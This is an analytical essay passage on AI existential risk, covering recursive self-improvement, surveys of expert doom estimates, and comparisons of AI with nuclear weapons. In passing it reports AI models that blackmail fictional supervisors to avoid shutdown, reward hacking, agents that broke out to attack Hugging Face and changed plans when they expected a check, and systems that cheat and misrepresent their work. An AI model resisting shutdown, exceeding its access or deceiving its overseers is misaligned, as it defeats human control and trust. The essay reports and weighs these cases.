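Companies now use AI to develop AI, so the feedback Good described exists in some form. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this figure, while The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher one. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both claims come from Anthropic, which sells Claude as a programmer and so gains when they impress readers. Its own models made the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

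But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Both results can be true because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic now spend so much effort checking Claude's code that review has become the bottleneck. The possible gain would be larger if the company could trust AI to do the checking too.

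According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely because it hasn't seen progress level off so far. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people keep choosing the direction of research, and Anthropic thinks it is on this path now. In the third, AI takes over its own development entirely, which would be Good's intelligence explosion if each generation improved the next quickly enough.

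*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, sets a stricter test. "Recursive self-improvement" is the usual modern name for the process Good described, but they complain that people use it for very different things. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has long had them. A self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer and requires AI to speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

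Cunningham and colleagues point out that some writers treat full automation of AI research as enough for such an acceleration. Their own conditions are based on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. In the equation above, a is an elasticity, and the condition is roughly that a exceeds 1 while labour and computing power stay constant. A company could replace every researcher with AI and still have an elasticity of 0.5, so the share of research that Claude leads shows how much work Anthropic has automated but not whether its progress will accelerate.

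Recent progress cannot settle the value of *a* either, because developers have also been buying many more chips. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can manage has been doubling faster since 2024. AI may be speeding up its own development, or companies may simply be spending more on it. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to estimate how much progress the extra computing power would have produced without help from AI.

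Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects more directly in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* In his reading, OpenAI's models have shown no improvement on tasks taken from the company's real research, where one would expect to see improvement if AI were already driving its own progress. A flat score is good evidence against an explosion in 2026. It does not show that one is impossible, because people still do the parts of the research that the models cannot, and the feedback would strengthen if the models learned to do them.

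## How the case that AI threatens humanity is made today

The present AI argument does not require an intelligence explosion, which would mainly leave less time to notice mistakes and correct them. Different writers word the argument differently, but most versions rest on five premises:

1. AI systems may come to surpass people at most of the work that matters, including science, programming, persuasion and military planning.
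2. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. Competition between companies and between states pushes developers to deploy systems before they understand them.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction.
5. People would lose the resulting conflict, and would die out or permanently lose control of their future.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. In 2023, the best systems managed only tasks that take people seconds. Success at such tasks is weaker evidence of how well AI would do work like diplomacy, where feedback is slower and vaguer.

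The premise about training rests on the fact that developers cannot determine a system's goals from its weights. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, based his warning at an October 2026 conference on this point, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm*. Reward hacking shows that a system can learn to score well without doing what its makers wanted. It is weaker evidence that a system would acquire a lasting goal of its own and pursue it across tasks.

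The evidence on competition between AI companies comes largely from their current and former staff. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that its staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". A company that wants to continue developing AI has an interest in blaming its rivals, but Coxon no longer had that interest.

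I. J. Good assumed in 1970 that a machine would want to stay switched on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would, because almost any goal is harder to reach once somebody has turned the machine off or changed its goal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. Researchers set up these situations to test the models, so the results show that a model can produce such a plan, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

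The last premise gets the least attention. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September that AI could design dangerous viruses, launch devastating cyberattacks, or cause chaos just by talking to people. But an AI needs electricity and chips, which people supply. If it killed everyone before machines could run the power stations and factories, it would soon stop working. It would have to wait until people had automated that work, or persuade enough people to keep doing it.

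The conclusion needs all five premises, so small disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about whether it is true. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a 59 per cent chance that all five are true (0.9^5), while someone who gives each 50 per cent gets 3 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that splitting a prediction into many steps can make it seem less likely than it is, because people forget that later steps usually become more probable once earlier ones have happened.

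### Misuse and the seizure of power

AI could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what somebody asked, such as helping a terrorist make a pathogen. Chan and colleagues explain that defenders might fall behind even if AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

A small group might instead use AI to take power and keep it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines did that work, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. A state might also use AI to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A dictatorship that nobody could remove would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would permanently lose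 most of its prospects.

Neither route requires a system with the wrong goals. Solving alignment might even help a dictator, who would want a perfectly obedient machine. Many researchers worry more about people than about machines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 thought the major risks lay in how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society.

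### Four texts and how sure they are

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, rely on all five premises and treat the conclusion as close to certain. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the default outcome is that humans lose control and die, though they do not claim to know when someone will build one. They compare the conflict to a chess game in which a person has no chance of beating a modern program.

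Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends mostly on the premise about training. They expect training to miss its target as natural selection did. Selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. The two predict AIs that do not hate people but have "weird, strange, alien preferences", in a sentence quoted in PrometheusRoot's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that most such preferences could be satisfied better without humans using up land and energy, so they think a small error in training would be as deadly as a large one.

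The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because developers can test a model and retrain it when it behaves badly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a system strong enough to get its way would behave. They may be right, but their argument also means that almost nothing people could observe beforehand would count against their prediction.

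In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that training can go badly wrong but rejects the claim that disaster is the default. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He thinks AI this powerful could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

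Amodei discusses five dangers. Only one, AI that acts against its makers, depends on the premises about wrong goals and resistance. The others are destructive misuse, the seizure of power, economic disruption and unforeseen side effects. By September he was more worried about speed. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" he called for slower development and independent evaluators, according to the Greek site Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article.

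The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They rely mainly on the premises about ability and competition, and add that people who leave AI research to machines may lose the expertise to find and fix problems. A system with the wrong goals could then pass them on to its successors. Their discussion of risks mentions extinction once, as the most extreme of the outcomes to which a loss of control "could potentially lead", and they give no probability for it. They also list reasons for hope, including the possibility that AI will excel in narrow fields long before it has broad abilities. The text's caution may reflect compromise as well as doubt, because people from rival companies had to agree on it.

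The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is more cautious still. It treats loss of control as one risk among many and says that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. It judged that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed for it but were improving in relevant ways. But that judgment dates from February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

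### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists company leaders who also did, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people should take the warning seriously because so many leading experts signed it, many of them independent of the industry. Their signatures show that they thought the risk worth working on, but the statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and people who put it at 1 in 2 could both have signed it.

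In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit organisation, published a more demanding statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and people as different as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Agreeing in 2023 that AI might cause extinction had required little of them, but signing the new statement would have meant agreeing to give up what they were trying to build.

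### Objections and replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and governments are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because even a very clever system can do only what its access and resources allow. They think firms will not put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in lesser work, and that monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs would contain most failures.

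The Hugging Face attack counts against part of this argument, because the agents gained access nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had isolated the agents badly, an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. But slow adoption in hospitals gives little protection if the danger arises inside AI companies, where staff already delegate much of their coding to AI. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people can repair such failures faster than the systems become more capable.

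Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that language models will lead to machines that surpass people. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works and so cannot plan well in it. Marcus argues that language models fail on problems unlike their training data, and that more computing power won't fix this. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent of the researchers thought that building AI as capable as a well-trained person would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 per cent thought such AI already existed.

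If LeCun and Marcus are right, the danger may be further off, but another method could still lead to it, and LeCun is working on one. Language models have also improved greatly since they first made these criticisms. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. Chan and colleagues concede that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work. These failures make the systems less useful, but they also support the premise that training does not reliably produce the intended goals.

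LeCun also denies that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. He argues that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce this desire. Russell's example of the coffee robot is a partial answer, since the robot resists being switched off without any wish to rule. But the robot pursues its goal single-mindedly, and a system trained to accept correction might not do so. This objection therefore also depends on what training produces.

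Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* names discrimination, privacy and labour rights as neglected subjects. TVW also warns that frightened legislators might write rules that suit the technology giants and burden their smaller competitors. It quotes LeCun as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, so he shares the fear of concentrated power, though not of extinction.

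Critics who say the argument distracts from AI's immediate harms are objecting to its effects, which does not show that any premise is false. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this objection in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who had read about existential risks from AI remained just as concerned about its immediate harms, which worried them more than the existential risks did. The experiments did not measure how legislators divide their time or foundations their money, so critics could still be right that the argument diverts these from immediate harms.

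### How likely experts think it is

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. In its general question, the group asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

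Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Only a tenth of those invited replied, so the result could overstate how common such worry is if worried researchers were more likely to answer. If they were twice as likely, for instance, the true share putting the risk at 10 per cent or more would be about 34 per cent. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

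The leader of AI Impacts' survey writes in the group's *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Still, the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098.

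Two other groups have answered the same question or a very similar one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
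| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | 10% | 10.2% |

The researchers' mean is well above their median because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a similar split in a newspaper survey that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called the evidence very weak or refused to give a number. Experience in forecasting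 also seems to matter. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, chosen for a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

The figure of 10 per cent recurs in estimates of AI risk, but it refers to different outcomes. On TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the researchers' median as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all", although the question also covered disempowerment. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of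 Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as one.

Since Coxon resigned, researchers have offered estimates that are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were constant, these would be about 1 and 33 per cent a year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without naming a period. Turner's estimate of one in three, which he called intuitive, includes a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who spoke only of a "meaningful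 risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The language models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, and 88 per cent of the models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk doubts that these answers are independent judgments. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts, and the models had probably learned the published figures in training, so treating their answers as further evidence would count the same human opinions twice.

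## What the early and present arguments share, and where they differ

Surveys cannot settle how dangerous AI is, so people look for precedents, and many choose nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and that the head of the United Nations proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But people also worried about other dangers between 1950 and 1969, and some of these resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do. The last row of the table gives the present argument about AI.

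| Source of danger | Does the technology itself act? | How it would do the harm | Evidence when the warning came | Who gains from building it | Who gave the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bombs | No, people decide to use them | Worldwide fallout | Bomb tests and fallout measurements, but no data on a large war | Governments that want to deter or defeat rivals | Szilard and other physicists, some of whom had worked on the bomb, and Russell |
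| Biological weapons | Germs spread by themselves, but people release them | Epidemics that nobody can stop | Past plagues, weapons programmes, early molecular genetics | Small states and blackmailers | Lederberg, a geneticist of bacteria |
| Technology in general | Hardly at all | Crises that outrun governments | Two world wars, the atomic bomb, the first computers | Nearly everyone | Von Neumann, who worked on bombs, missiles and computers |
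| Population growth | No | Crowding | 24 estimates of past population | Each family that wants children | Von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering |
| Learning machines | Yes | Pursuing the wrong purpose faster than people can step in | A draughts program | Factory owners and armies | Wiener, a mathematician who studied control |
| Machines that design machines | Yes | Outthinking people and taking control | Almost none | Whoever owns the first one | Turing and Good, wartime codebreakers |
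| Advanced AI (2025–26) | Yes | Resisting correction while pursuing the wrong goals, or helping people do harm | Cheating and break-outs by weaker systems | AI companies, their customers and governments | Researchers, company heads and former staff |

### Ancestors and analogues

Wiener, Turing and Good were the only early writers covered here who feared a machine that acts by itself, and their reasoning is part of the present argument about AI. If Samuel were right that a machine can pursue only the purpose its makers had in mind, training could not produce the wrong goals, and one premise of that argument would fail. If machines could not help design better machines, people who expect AI to surpass humans within a few years would need another reason. No premise about AI depends on Szilard's arithmetic about radioactive dust or on the curve von Foerster fitted.

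Later writers also took ideas directly from the early ones. Yudkowsky's paper on the intelligence explosion quotes Good's argument. Good's story of a machine that has its opponents ridiculed and then imprisoned is an early version of the premise that AI would resist correction. But the ideas have changed. Wiener mostly blamed people who state their purpose badly, while researchers now worry that a machine may learn a goal nobody stated.

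Wiener and Good explained why such a machine might be dangerous, but they said much less about why people would keep building one they feared. Von Neumann, Russell and Lederberg did discuss why people build dangerous things, and their arguments resemble the present claim that competition will lead people to build dangerous AI. Of the three, Lederberg also comes closest to being a direct source for a present argument, because the fear that AI will help terrorists make a pathogen depends on his claim that germ weapons could become cheap. In that argument, however, the AI only supplies expertise, and a person still decides whether to use it.

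### Joy's essay of 2000

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, combined the two kinds of warning. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He said his unease began in autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

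According to The Register (2000), Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a tiny robot that copies itself could spread from a single release. In passages reprinted on a University of Washington course page, Joy writes that the new technologies will not require large facilities or rare raw materials, so individuals could misuse them with knowledge alone. Lederberg had made much the same argument about germ weapons, and Joy extended it to machines. He also shared Good's expectation that computers would become more intelligent than people.

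Joy took his model of what scientists should do from the nuclear age. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes his regret that the Pugwash meetings had begun "roughly 15 years too late". Fifteen years before the first meeting was 1942, when American physicists were starting to build the bomb during a world war and could hardly have held a conference with their German colleagues. If scientists usually take a danger seriously only once their governments are competing over it, Joy's advice to meet earlier is hard to follow.

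John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had tunnel vision, because he looked at the technologies and ignored the social forces that shape how people use them. So far, their argument about robots has held up better than Joy's, since nobody has built the self-replicating kind he feared.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Joy worried about three particular technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether any technology might be fatal, and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

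He asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world today, and no police force could catch them all.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per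 cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology threatens extinction.

Von Neumann had said much of this in 1955, although Bostrom does not list his essay among the references. Both blame the danger on the way the world is organised, and von Neumann's word "underorganized" is a fair summary of the semi-anarchic condition. Both also think that nobody can stop technology as a whole. But von Neumann described a single crisis, while Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be ruinous:

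- A technology may make mass destruction so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it, as Lederberg and Joy feared.
- Powerful states may have both the means of mass destruction and a strong reason to use it. Von Neumann thought they did in the late 1940s.
- Many people may each do a little harm that adds up to a disaster. Von Foerster's crowded planet is an example, and so is the warming from carbon dioxide.
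- A technology may carry a hidden risk, so that well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident. Edward Teller worried about this when he asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

The distinctions matter because protection against one danger may be useless against another. For example, a perfect police force could stop a lone terrorist but not its own government. Bostrom also argues that a defence helps most if it arrives before the weapon it counters.

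He also explains why reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many such people a new weapon would require. It could be anywhere from one to a hundred thousand. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the chance of disaster by only about 6 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 divided by 5). He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

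Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, and it would be hard to refute, because however many inventions prove harmless, the next one could still be a black ball. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to find a technology that makes their destruction nearly inevitable. He thinks the truth may lie anywhere between the two. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands to show that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have hardly seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could set the whole surface alight. The example shows that the absence of a past disaster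 is only weak evidence that a world is safe, though it gives no reason to think that the Earth resembles that planet.

Bostrom's paper discusses AI mainly as an example of the second danger, in a note about companies or countries racing to build superintelligence. A leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody who takes bigger risks. As a nuclear parallel, he imagines that calculations in the 1940s had shown a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

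Bostrom's hypothesis captures the premise about competition very well, but an AI that pursues its own goals fits none of its four types of vulnerability neatly. The closest is the hidden accident, but unlike an accident, such an AI could try to stop people from shutting it down. The hypothesis generalises von Neumann's argument and leaves out most of what Wiener and Good added.

Critics have paid more attention to Bostrom's discussion of protection. He argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance could guard against most black balls, and imagines a society where everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. In a forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter complains that people often misread this as a claim that mass surveillance is necessary. Bostrom does say that the hypothesis, to the extent that it is likely, is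 a reason to create such powers. He also says they could entrench a tyranny, and he does not say which consideration outweighs the other.

### What the warnings have in common

Von Neumann wrote in 1955 that technologies are "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", but tend to increase instability. AI fits this description much better than hydrogen bombs do. A nuclear power station cannot explode like a bomb, so a government that wants a bomb has to build one separately. But an AI model that can find a flaw in a program for an owner who wants to repair it can also find that flaw for a thief.

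The early writers also thought that governments were too slow. Von Neumann repeated a remark from the First World War that the admiral commanding the British battle fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon". With the explosives people would have by 1980, he wrote, the globe would be "dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable". Bostrom adds that states need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, bargain over it and set up the means to carry it out, and that one reluctant country can delay it for decades. The superpowers feared nuclear war for over forty years but kept most of their weapons until the Cold War was ending. States acted faster to protect the ozone layer, where chemical companies could sell substitutes. How far this applies to AI depends on how quickly AI advances. If it spreads as slowly as electricity did, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect,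 governments will have decades to adjust.

In both periods, rivalry puts those who hold back at a disadvantage, though with AI it may also undermine some attempts at safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for patents. In it, spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if its developer releases it now, and a 6 per cent chance after another year's work. The developer finds 20 per cent too high and waits. Then somebody invents a safety technique that halves both risks. With a rival close behind, the developer accepts the 10 per cent risk and releases the system at once, so the invention has raised the risk from 6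 per cent to 10. A developer with a large lead would wait and reduce it to 3 per cent.

In both periods, the people who gave the warnings were often the people who built the technology. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret, which required telling them why. In 1939 he and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and the United States eventually responded by building one. Nielsen thinks something similar has happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what are now the leading companies.

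Insiders know the most about what their technology can do, but their motives may be mixed. An executive who calls his product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. A warning can still be true regardless of its effects or who benefits from it. Szilard's warning was accurate, even though it led to the project he came to regret.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

A bomb has no goals, and it explodes only if somebody decides to use it or an accident sets it off, so plans to prevent nuclear war concentrate on the people in charge. Deterrence works on leaders who want to survive. It would work much less well against an AI that acted against its makers, and good relations between governments would not remove the danger either. This difference makes AI the harder problem if AI systems acquire lasting goals of their own, though nobody has yet shown that they do. It also gives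 some reason for hope, because an AI, unlike a bomb, can refuse to do harm on moral grounds. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The evidence for the bomb's power was far better than the evidence for AI's is now. By 1955 physicists had measured blast, heat and fallout in dozens of tests, while nobody has observed an AI that surpasses people at everything, so people who call AI as certain a danger as the bomb overstate their case. The difference in evidence is smaller for extinction, because no test could measure the effect of a thousand explosions, and Russell and Kahn both overlooked the effects of smoke. But a single test could expose a large mistake, as Castle Bravo did. Bostrom explains that the bomb's designers had assumed that only one kind of lithium in its fuel would contribute to the reaction, when the other kind contributed even more.

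AI developers can learn from weaker systems in the same way, but they cannot safely run the most important experiment, which is to test a system strong enough to defeat them. A bomb also behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, whereas the agents in July 2026 changed their plans because they expected a check.

Governments built the early bombs, whereas companies build most AI, and do so for profit. A court or a regulator can stop a company far more easily than anyone could have stopped the Manhattan Project. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1,000 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion. The profit motive therefore gives a company good reason to prevent everyday failures that drive away customers, but much too little reason to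 prevent a catastrophe. Managers who believe in the danger may also want to prevent one because they fear for their own lives.

Giving up a widely used technology also means losing its benefits. Lederberg could tell Congress that the United States had nothing to lose by renouncing germ warfare, but AI earns its developers large sums and may speed up the search for new medicines. AI's many uses make restraint harder and give machines access to more of the world than any bomb had. They also let millions of customers discover faults early, at least those that appear in ordinary use.

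The last difference is in the materials. The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can detect. Energy and money don't explain why only nine states have these weapons. Nielsen calculates that the electricity needed to match a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. One large American bomb cost roughly $8,000 per kiloton.

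Advanced chips play a similar part in AI, because developers need large numbers of them to train a leading model and only a few companies can make them. Hatz reports two weaknesses that Sastry and colleagues found in the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find, and the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. Someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a warhead, can make as many copies as they have computers to run. Training a leading model therefore resembles building a hydrogen bomb, but once the model is released or stolen, the danger looks more like the one Joy described.

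### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some critics think these differences make the comparison harmful. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls basing AI policy on the nuclear comparison "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. It warns that the analogy leads people to expect too much from efforts to stop models spreading, and to think too much about weapons and too little about prosperity. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls comparisons with a sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple and warns that they could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

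The first criticism is strong against proposals to copy nuclear treaties, but much weaker against a comparison with von Neumann's essay, which was about useful technology in general. The second is a fair warning about language, though an analogy that encourages bad thinking can still be accurate. The warning also applies to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which told readers to choose between ending the human race and renouncing war.

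Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, defends the analogy while accepting nearly all the differences. She found that researchers mostly use it for purposes that do not require AI and the bomb to be alike. They borrow terms from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Researchers also use nuclear history to identify failures to avoid, and to remind people that governments once seriously discussed bold proposals, such as placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control. She thinks they can learn even from a policy that worked for the bomb but would fail for AI.

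This is a sensible defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit, because both likenesses and differences count in its favour. Hatz's method also favours her conclusion, because she included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and few of the writers she covered were likely to think the comparison worthless. Two of them, Zaidi and Dafoe, point out that there is only one nuclear age to learn from. Nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered and which were lucky.

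Critics and defenders of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI argue mostly about policy. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly look to the birth of the bomb for lessons about superintelligence, and asks how apt the analogy is. It seems apt enough to be useful for judging how rival governments might behave. It doesn't help estimate the chance that AI will escape human control, because the people who draw it often already assume the dangers are comparable.

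## Remedies proposed then and now

### International control

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission and told its members they had come to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

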